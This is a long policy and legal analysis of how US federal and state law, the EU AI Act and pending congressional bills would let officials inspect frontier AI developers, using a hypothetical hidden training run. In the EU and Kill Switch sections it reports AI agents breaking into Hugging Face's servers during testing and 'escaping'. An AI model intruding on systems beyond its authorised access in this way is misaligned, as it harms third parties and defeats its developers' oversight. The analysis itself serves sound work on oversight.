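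However, the developer controls the building and could change a file between visits. The agency can guard against this by having the developer keep a sealed copy of each file while inspectors take away only its hash, or fingerprint. The hash reveals nothing useful about a large file.

In the example, inspectors should copy the job logs, which are small, and examine the checkpoints and code on site. The statute should set a security standard and a deletion date for everything the agency copies, and require the agency to tell the developer promptly about any breach.

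### Police, intelligence agencies and politicians

Inspection data would interest many officials who have no role in AI safety. The Trade Secrets Act is aimed at disclosure, and officials can argue that passing information to another federal office for official purposes is lawful. *Kordel* also lets the government use evidence from a regulatory inquiry in a criminal case, unless it pursued the inquiry solely to build the prosecution or acted in bad faith. Staff messages that a developer shared with a safety inspector could therefore be used in an immigration or tax case.

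Intelligence agencies have a particular interest in findings about hacking, because a report on a model's hacking skills could help them plan their own operations. The developer's foreign customers would have reason to worry about that. The Director of National Intelligence has legal access to intelligence related to national security that any federal agency collects, unless another law or agreed guidelines provide otherwise. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the White House task force on AI oversight.

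Political misuse is also a realistic fear after a judge found that the administration had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic. Tax law has the most developed protections against this. After President Nixon's White House sought tax information on his opponents, Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code in 1976 to make returns confidential by default. Prosecutors in ordinary criminal cases generally need a judge's order to see them, and taxpayers can sue over unlawful disclosure. A 1998 law bars the President and his staff from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer. These rules still need to be enforced. In 2025 the tax authorities gave immigration officials thousands of taxpayers' addresses before a federal judge halted the practice that November.

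In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's own file copies of its confidential census forms, because census law protected only the government's copies. Congress extended protection to the file copies the next year. Without a similar clause in an AI inspection law, a rival or another agency could subpoena a developer for its copy of a confidential compute report.

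An AI statute could combine these rules. It would name the purposes for which the agency may use inspection data and require a court order before police or prosecutors receive any, with exceptions for imminent danger and for lying to inspectors. It would bar political appointees outside the agency from requesting a developer's file and let the developer sue for damages over improper disclosures. A log of everyone who opened the file would help the developer learn of those disclosures so that it could sue.

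A later Congress can repeal any confidentiality protection that a statute gives to inspection data. In 1942 Congress suspended census confidentiality for the war, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. Deleting the data on a fixed date is the only safeguard that survives such a change, because data already deleted cannot be disclosed.

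| Claim or danger | Leading case | Protective clause | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a trade secret is a taking | *Monsanto* (1984) | Confidentiality by default; a list of facts the agency may publish about later runs | Developers need no licence, so the government offers nothing in exchange |
| Release under a public records request | *Argus Leader* (2019) | Written assurance of privacy; an Exemption 3 clause that covers agency findings | Secrecy could hide a danger or an agency's failure |
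| Compelled factual reports | *Full Value Advisors* (2011) | Confidential filing of numbers, dates and test results | Courts may apply strict scrutiny to reports on internal models |
| Compelled opinions or public statements | *X Corp.* (2024); *NIFLA* (2018) | No required predictions; the agency makes its own assessments | Regulators lose the developer's own view of the risk |
| Self-incrimination by the company | *Braswell* (1988) | A duty to name someone who can answer | Little |
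| Self-incrimination by an employee | *Garrity* (1967) | Immunity for compelled answers; no official pressure to dismiss | Prosecutors may lose their case |
| Theft of weights or safety findings | None | On-site review, fingerprints and deletion dates | The developer controls the place of review |
| Use by police, intelligence agencies or politicians | *Kordel* (1970) | Named purposes, court orders, access logs and a right to sue | Officials may break the rules, and Congress may repeal them |

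## What the European Union and US states have enacted

The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives the European Commission many powers that American officials lack. The Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. Its AI Office does most of this work. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 2, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so American developers that sell their models in Europe are covered.

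Every provider must keep technical documentation on its models, including the compute and time used in training. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The 33-day run in the example would cross the threshold after about 3.3 days, so if the Act covers models still in training, the notice would be due by day 17.

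### Requests for information

The Commission usually starts with a request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it ask providers for the documentation they have to keep and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. The AI Office may talk to the provider first. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

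A provider must answer a request from the Commission under Article 91. If it does not, the Commission can fine it without first asking a court to enforce the request, whereas an American agency has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena. Article 91 does not give the Commission a separate power to order a company to preserve records, so a provider that deletes its logs on a fixed schedule may have nothing left to supply when the request arrives.

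In the example, the Commission could use Article 91 to obtain the job logs if it needed them to check the declared compute or to decide whether the developer should have sent a notice. It might also be able to obtain stored staff messages about whether to send one. The closest precedent comes from competition law. In 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook to produce internal documents that matched a list of search terms, and the company objected that the terms would bring in employees' private affairs. A judge suspended the demand for sensitive personal documents until the Commission agreed to examine them in a virtual data room, with safeguards over who could see them. The EU's General Court upheld the demand in 2023. A request limited to one run and a few months would be easier to defend than the one to Facebook.

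### Access to the model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It may do so to judge compliance when the answers to an information request are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send questions to the model, or through other technical means, including the source code.

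*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules adopted on 20 July 2026, allows evaluators' access to a model to include its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Their access may match every level that the provider gives its own employees. The provider may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. This is more than OpenAI has offered in its voluntary pilot.

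The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. This rule protects independence but may make it harder to appoint the most experienced evaluators, who have worked with the leading developers. The provider can object in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection plainly proves that the expert does not qualify.

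All of this access concerns a model. The phrase "infrastructure used for hosting" would let evaluators work on the machines that run the model, but reading it as a right to physically inspect a training cluster would be a stretch. Article 92 also does not cover staff email. The procedural rules mention information shared in "real or near real-time" and let the Commission set the method and duration. That provision governs how data reaches the Commission and does not itself oblige anyone to supply a feed, so it is weak authority for continuous monitoring of compute.

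### Orders, fines and the provider's defences

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can, where necessary and appropriate, ask a provider to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises in June were not binding commitments of this kind.

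The procedural rules add interim measures for urgent cases. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely on first examination. A provider could challenge this provision because the Act directed the Commission to write procedures and safeguards for fines, and an order blocking a product seems to go beyond procedure. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

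Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so when a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for such providers, ignores an information request or answers it misleadingly, fails to carry out a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with a $200,000 criminal fine for an organisation that defies a demand under section 705 of the US Defense Production Act.

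Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can then see the Commission's file. The provider's outside lawyers and experts normally see the documents unredacted, while its own staff see versions without other companies' secrets. Companies must mark the business secrets in what they submit and justify those claims. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it must give the company a week to object before disclosing the information. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new request or step in the proceedings restarts the period, up to ten years in total.

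According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on product surveillance, including the right to be given reasons for a decision and normally ten working days to comment before it takes effect. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* adds that the EU's Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A lawsuit in the EU courts does not automatically suspend the decision, so a provider that wants to withhold its weights until a judge has ruled must ask for a suspension. An American company, by contrast, is normally entitled to pre-compliance review.

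### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers before the AI Office. One group of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

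The letters were headed "Simple request for information", but they appear to be binding. In competition law and in the AI Act's rules on AI systems, a company may decline a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones. Under it, the provider "shall supply" the information, and failure to do so is punishable under Article 101.

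On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic another round of questions, this time about the summer's break-ins, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but these did not give the Commission complete information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. This is a serious limit on any law that relies on self-reporting, since a company cannot report an incident it has missed.

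KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, says the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests. The Commission has imposed no fine, and there is no public evidence that it has used Article 92 to examine a model.

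### Whether the Act covers a model that nobody can buy

The planned proceedings depend on whether the Act covers models still in testing, which also matters for the example. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

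In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but considers that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This is hard to reconcile with the text if the company has never released the model, because breaking into someone's server does not place a product on the market. The Commission's position is stronger if customers were already using the model when the company tested it again. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that stem from "development", as KultureGeek notes, which suggests that legislators did not mean to ignore everything before a release.

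The official's concession helps the developer of an undeclared run, because the Commission has in effect said that it would not apply the rules to tests of a new model that never left the company's machines. But under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and providers should document it from then on. The developer would clearly have a duty to notify if it planned to sell the model in Europe, but that duty would be doubtful if it meant to use the model only for its own research.

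### What Brussels inspectors can do in other fields

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act do not authorize the Commission to enter a building, question employees or seal a room. The Commission has had those powers in competition cases for decades. Under Regulation 1/2003, its inspectors may enter a company's premises without notice, examine and copy business records on any medium, ask staff for explanations and seal offices overnight. A company that obstructs an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its turnover. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million for a broken seal.

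Companies sometimes win challenges to these inspections. In 2015 the Court of Justice partly sided with the railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its inspectors on a second complaint that the inspection decision did not cover, so they had not found documents about that complaint by chance. The Court accepted, however, that the Commission does not need a judge's warrant in every case, as long as courts can fully review the inspection afterward. US law, by contrast, usually requires a judge's approval before officials enter business premises.

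The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows similar inspections and lets inspectors require a company to explain its algorithms and data handling. These powers cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under this law over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security. Inspectors could not use the law to look for a training run at a company that operates no designated platform. They could use competition law only if they suspected a breach of competition rules.

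### The new inspection power for AI systems

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added an inspection power to the AI Act. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), officials of the AI Office may enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms or files. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared an earlier draft of these powers with competition inspections, and the final text remains similar to them.

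Where national law requires a judge's approval for an inspection, the AI Office must ask for it. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and can ask why the office suspects an infringement, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the office's file. If a company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help the office, with the police if needed. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data and documents, which would close the deletion gap in Article 91.

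Article 75a covers AI systems, the products people use, not the underlying models. The European Commission's *Article 75* limits it mainly to systems whose maker also developed the underlying model and systems built into very large platforms. Most frontier developers sell a chatbot based on their own model, so they fall within it. An inspection must still serve the AI Office's supervision of that chatbot. If the suspected training run was meant to produce the chatbot's next version, the office might persuade a court that the run and the chatbot were connected. If it produced a model for internal research, the developer could fairly call the inspection a pretext. But the Act lets officials use what they collect for any of its purposes, so records copied in a lawful inspection could prompt a later request about the model.

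The power also applies only within the EU. Inspectors could enter the example's data centre if it were in Ireland and had the necessary link to a chatbot, but not if it were in Texas. They might be able to copy records stored in America if staff in a Dublin office could open them, but a developer that expected an inspection could restrict its European employees' access.

### California and New York

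The main state laws on frontier developers are California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026. Both rely on reports that developers write themselves. Congress could override these laws, and some members want it to.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue |
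| Main reports | A published safety framework; a report with each new model; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | A published safety framework; safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None |
| Right of entry for officials | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
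| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Neither law requires a company to declare a training run. The developer in the example would become subject to SB 53 as soon as it began training a model that it intended to take past 10^26 operations, but it would have to report on that model only when it released it. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This is the closest requirement to a report on hidden work, but the summary need not list training runs or the compute behind them.

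The states can still obtain some records through older powers. California's Government Code lets the Attorney General subpoena documents and witnesses in an investigation, and SB 53 gives grounds for one if a developer misstates its catastrophic risks or fails to follow its own published framework. For instance, if the framework promised a safety test at a fixed point in every large training run and the developer skipped one, the Attorney General could seek logs and messages, as the FTC could. New York's Attorney General can also subpoena businesses over repeated fraud or illegality. Without a broken promise or a missing report, either office would struggle to justify its demand.

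SB 53 may produce better evidence through employees' reports. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who told the state about the run could provide the specific facts needed for a subpoena or a warrant. The advantage of New York's RAISE Act is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its examiners know how to question a company about its records, although the Act does not give them the access that bank examiners have.

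Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with outside checks on AI developers. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced, would have let private organisations approved by the Attorney General certify developers. Certification was voluntary and gave a developer a defence against some lawsuits, but a company that had hidden a training run would have little reason to apply. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enroll with a state agency, meet standards of conduct and independence, and be subject to public complaints. Such rules can make an audit more trustworthy, but they do not oblige a developer to have one. Neither bill, as introduced, would have given the agency access to a developer's logs, facilities or messages.

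### Illinois and the limits on every state

The Fourth Amendment and the Wiretap Act limit Illinois officials as they limit federal ones, regardless of what reports and audits the state requires under SB 315. In the example, the officials could demand job logs and stored messages if a state statute authorised it, but they would normally need a warrant to enter the data centre and could not read messages live. Illinois is also one of the states that generally prohibit secretly recording a private conversation without every party's consent.

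A required audit would not remove these limits, because an auditor sees only what the law or its contract with the developer allows. An audit law would help in the example only if it covered compute as well as safety procedures and let the state obtain the auditor's working papers. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its published framework could miss a run that the company had left out.

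Territory also limits state laws. A developer with headquarters in San Francisco may train its models in Texas on chips rented from a Seattle company. California can require reports from a developer that does business there, but its officials have no authority to enter a building in Texas. The staff who know about the training run are more likely to be in California, so subpoenas for documents and testimony are more useful to the state than a right of entry.

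### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory power to compel developers, so like CAISI it depends on agreements. In the example, it could request all three things but could not require the developer to provide any of them. Another British authority might be able to demand some of the records under its own statute, for instance in a competition or data protection case, but only if it suspected a breach of that law.

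## Drafting a federal statute and judging the pending bills

No American law gives officials a general right to inspect a frontier developer, so Congress would have to create that right. Members of Congress and one developer wrote several proposals in 2026. Most would put private auditors inside the companies and let officials read the auditors' reports.

### A drafting checklist

A court will not supply a power that Congress left out. The limits on each kind of access suggest nine matters that an inspection statute should settle in its own text:

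1. Coverage should depend on compute, with no minimum revenue, and should extend to the cloud providers and landlords who hold records or control the site.
2. One named agency should hold the powers, and its investigators should work separately from officials who test models by agreement.
3. Each power needs its own trigger, such as the size of a run for a notice, relevance to a legal duty for a records demand, and specific evidence or a neutral schedule for a visit.
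4. Separate clauses should authorise reports, records demands, entry, tests, installed equipment and access to stored messages. A power to intercept live messages would have to be express.
5. The statute should say who decides when a company refuses, how quickly, and whether fines run in the meantime.
6. Confidentiality rules should cover the agency's own findings and its contractors, and should limit use by police, intelligence agencies and politicians.
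7. Penalties should cost more than concealment is worth, and the agency should seek them in court.
8. Standing duties to report should expire unless Congress renews them, but demands that the agency has already served should remain enforceable.
9. The agency needs several years of guaranteed money.

Compute is a better test of coverage than revenue because a company can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act used revenue alone. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bills, called this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder whose new company raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The statute should let the agency lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, since better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

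Choosing the agency is harder. The Commerce Department has the most expertise, because it houses the centre that tests models and the bureau that controls exports. But developers give the testing centre their models voluntarily, and they would probably share less if the same officials could fine them. The Department of Homeland Security has the same problem, because its cybersecurity agency depends on companies reporting their own weaknesses. Wherever Congress puts the inspectors, it could let the testing staff refuse to give them information that developers shared voluntarily, except in an emergency.

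The June draft would have given the testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Fees could raise that much. If five companies split the cost equally, each would pay $20 million a year, about 0.6% of the minimum annual AI spending for the later bill's top tier.

### Why fines may need a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited the power of agencies to impose fines themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. Its own administrative judge heard the case, and the Commission ordered a penalty of $300,000. The Court held, six to three, that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in many civil cases, entitled Jarkesy to a jury in federal court. It relied mainly on the purpose of the penalty, which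 was to punish rather than compensate. It added that the charge closely resembled fraud, which juries have tried for centuries.

An older case, *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), helps agencies. The Court let the government fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury because Congress had created duties that did not exist at common law. The majority in *Jarkesy* distinguished that decision but did not overrule it.

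A duty to declare a training run has no common-law counterpart either, so the government could argue that an agency may enforce it with its own fines. A charge that a developer filed a misleading report looks much more like fraud. The two charges would often arise together, because a company that hides a run will usually omit it from a report that it signs as complete.

The safer design is for the Attorney General to sue for penalties in federal district court. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a pollution case, a jury then decides whether the company broke the law and the judge sets the amount. This takes longer, but it need not delay an inspection, because a judge can issue an injunction without a jury, ordering the company to hand over logs or admit inspectors, and enforce it through contempt.

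### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan turned its frontier AI provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced with two more members from each party on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

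The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. Any company that has begun training a model above 10^26 operations must report serious incidents within 72 hours and publish a report with each new model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months must also publish a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which continuously judges whether the framework is good enough. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies fall in the top tier.

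These private organisations have the strongest access. A developer must give them the unredacted materials, records, systems and staff that they reasonably need, which could include job logs, stored messages and interviews with engineers. The Commerce Department receives their reports at least every six months and can ask for the supporting material. It can also order an extra assessment, for instance after an incident.

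Officials get no subpoena power, no right to enter a site and no right to logs that an auditor has not collected. No clause requires a company to declare a training run. The registration form covers owners, offices and contacts but leaves out models, chips and data centres. In the running example, the agency's best course would be to order an extra assessment and hope the auditor asked for the logs. That would work only if the developer was in the top tier and the Department needed the assessment to check earlier findings, follow up on corrective actions or monitor a significant change in risk.

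The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and can precede the full written finding. The penalty for violating it is up to $10 million a day. But when ordering a developer to stop a run, the Secretary would have no right to see the records that show what the run is, or to send someone to check that it has stopped. The same section makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would not clearly have prevented the June export order against Anthropic, which cited military intelligence in foreign countries. It would also not affect existing powers to demand information, such as section 705.

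Courts would impose the penalties, so *Jarkesy* is not a problem, but the penalties may be too small. A developer that kept its auditor away from the logs for all 33 days of the example run would risk a fine of up to $33 million. The run needs about 79 million chip-hours, which would cost almost $160 million at an assumed $2 each, so the maximum fine would be about a fifth of the computing bill.

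The auditors' access also raises a Fourth Amendment question. A statute that forces a company to admit a private examiner, whose results then go to the government, resembles the railway testing rules in *Skinner*, where the Supreme Court treated tests by private railroads as government searches. A developer that refused in good faith could argue its case when the Attorney General sued, but the daily fine could keep growing while it waited for a ruling, adding $60 million over sixty days. Congress could remove most of the problem by suspending fines until a judge rules on the objection.

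The bill's other faults are easier to correct. Under one clause, the Commerce Department receives the annual audit report with the developer's redactions, but another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy. The bill exempts auditors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act ("section 552") but does not cite the paragraph that a statute must cite to qualify for Exemption 3. It also does not protect legal privilege or create an exception to the Stored Communications Act, so a company could hesitate to give auditors access to systems that hold lawyers' advice or customers' prompts.

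The June draft had some useful provisions that the later bill lacks. It included whistleblower protections, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The Cato Institute noted that the draft's provisions on the testing centre would have expired after three years, and that the centre would have reported to Congress on gaps in its own legal authority. The draft's method of access was similar to the later bill's. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Trahan's office describes private organisations, licensed by the centre, that would have "sufficient access to company materials" and would have to send the centre their audits.

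### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is about stopping AI systems, but it would give officials more investigative power than the FRONTIER Act. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

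The Department could subpoena testimony and documents for the purposes of the Act, which could include logs and stored messages about an incident. After ordering a company to restrict a system, the Department must check compliance through an audit, telemetry (automatic readings from the system), on-site inspection or other forensic review. The bill therefore allows on-site inspections only to verify an order. It does not mention warrants, and a court would probably require one if the company refused entry, as the Supreme Court did for workplace inspections. The company must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry once it receives an order. *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, presents the forensic records as a way to learn from failures.

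The bill covers a system only if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The example's run would exceed that threshold at $2 per chip-hour but fall just below it at $1.25, so a fall in rental prices could put a large model outside the bill's scope. The company must also sell access to the system and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This excludes a model that a developer has just trained or uses only for its own research, because it has earned no revenue. The Department must revise both definitions every year and could correct this by rule, but only as far as a court would read the word "update" to allow.

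It could not correct the definition of an incident in the same way. The bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which might exclude OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal evaluation, using a model that OpenAI had not released. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The government could argue that an agent on another company's servers has left the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". A better definition would exclude only events that stay inside the test environment. The FRONTIER Act has no testing exclusion for "loss of control", so a developer would probably have to report a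 similar breach under that bill.

The Department could itself impose fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order, after offering the company a hearing. *Jarkesy* puts this arrangement in doubt. The amounts depend partly on culpability and past violations, which suggests that the fines are punishment. The government would cite *Atlas Roofing* in response, because a duty to maintain an off switch is new. The bill also lets the Attorney General sue for "appropriate relief", and Congress could avoid the dispute by moving the fines into that lawsuit.

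### Anthropic's draft and the Senate proposals

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that Anthropic drafted and privately gave to members of Congress. The bill builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June, which covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the Department would review each developer regularly and report imminent risks of specified kinds within 72 hours.

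The Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from sudden orders like the one Anthropic received in June, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection. But the Department would need persuasive evidence before it went to court. The summary describes no government power to subpoena records or enter a site, so most of that evidence would have to come from the evaluators or the company.

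Senators have proposed more AI frameworks than inspection powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 291-page draft of March 2026 would require federal safety evaluations of advanced AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's proposal for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead model testing and verification, and Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal for prompt reports of incidents, including unsafe self-improvement. Requiring developers to submit models for testing would not by itself give officials access to the developers' job logs or messages.

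By contrast, the text of S. 4656 published by Congress defines reportable incidents for companies that supply frontier models to a federal department under contract. A contract can add audit rights without the constitutional difficulties of a general inspection law, but a developer could avoid those audits by declining the work.

| Proposal | Entry by officials | Documents and compute data | Staff and agent messages | Left to private auditors |
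|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | None | Auditors' reports and supporting material; no direct demand for logs | Only what auditors collect | Nearly all examination of records, systems and staff |
| Great American AI Act draft | None in its audit section | Audit reports | None for officials in its audit section | Audits of compliance and safety frameworks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only to verify an order | Subpoenas for the purposes of the Act; telemetry after an order | Stored messages by subpoena | Nothing specific |
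| Anthropic's draft, as summarised | None described | Incident reports and evaluators' warnings | None described | Regular review of developers and models |
| Blackburn's draft, as summarised | None described | Results of federal safety evaluations | None described | Bias audits |

### Employees as a source

An employee can tell an agency about a run that its developer has not reported. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a developer's own engineer, report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it would not bar her employer from dismissing her for it. The Department would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public.

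Obernolte has a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460), which Lieu co-sponsors. H.R. 8516 combines more than 20 earlier proposals and includes support for whistleblowers. Neither bill had reached a committee vote by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Since 2016, federal trade secret law has protected people who confidentially disclose a secret to the government solely to report a suspected violation of law. In the running example, if no law requires the developer to declare the run, the engineer who reveals it may have no violation to report. A duty to declare large runs would make her disclosure safer and give the agency grounds for a warrant.

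A whistleblower clause should protect people who complain to a manager first. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that one securities law protected only employees who had reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a man fired after complaining internally had no claim under it. The clause should also cover contractors, since the people who maintain the machines often work for another company. Congress could also add rewards, as the Commission does by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. But a reward tied to fines gives nothing to an engineer who reports a danger before anyone has broken a rule.

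### The dispute over state laws

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill overriding state AI laws, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override has no time limit but is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the Act's targets, although the word "new" alone could suggest that laws already in force survive.

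Supporters of a single federal rule argue that a developer should not have to answer to fifty regulators for one model. Their case is strongest for audits, where two states could demand different tests of the same system. Opponents want federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Lieu would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding the federal standard, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower override in the July bill but wanted further changes. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) takes the same position.

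Timing strengthens the opponents' argument. The override would apply on the day the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a way of receiving incident reports. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce its own reporting duties. Congress could fix this by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement takes effect.

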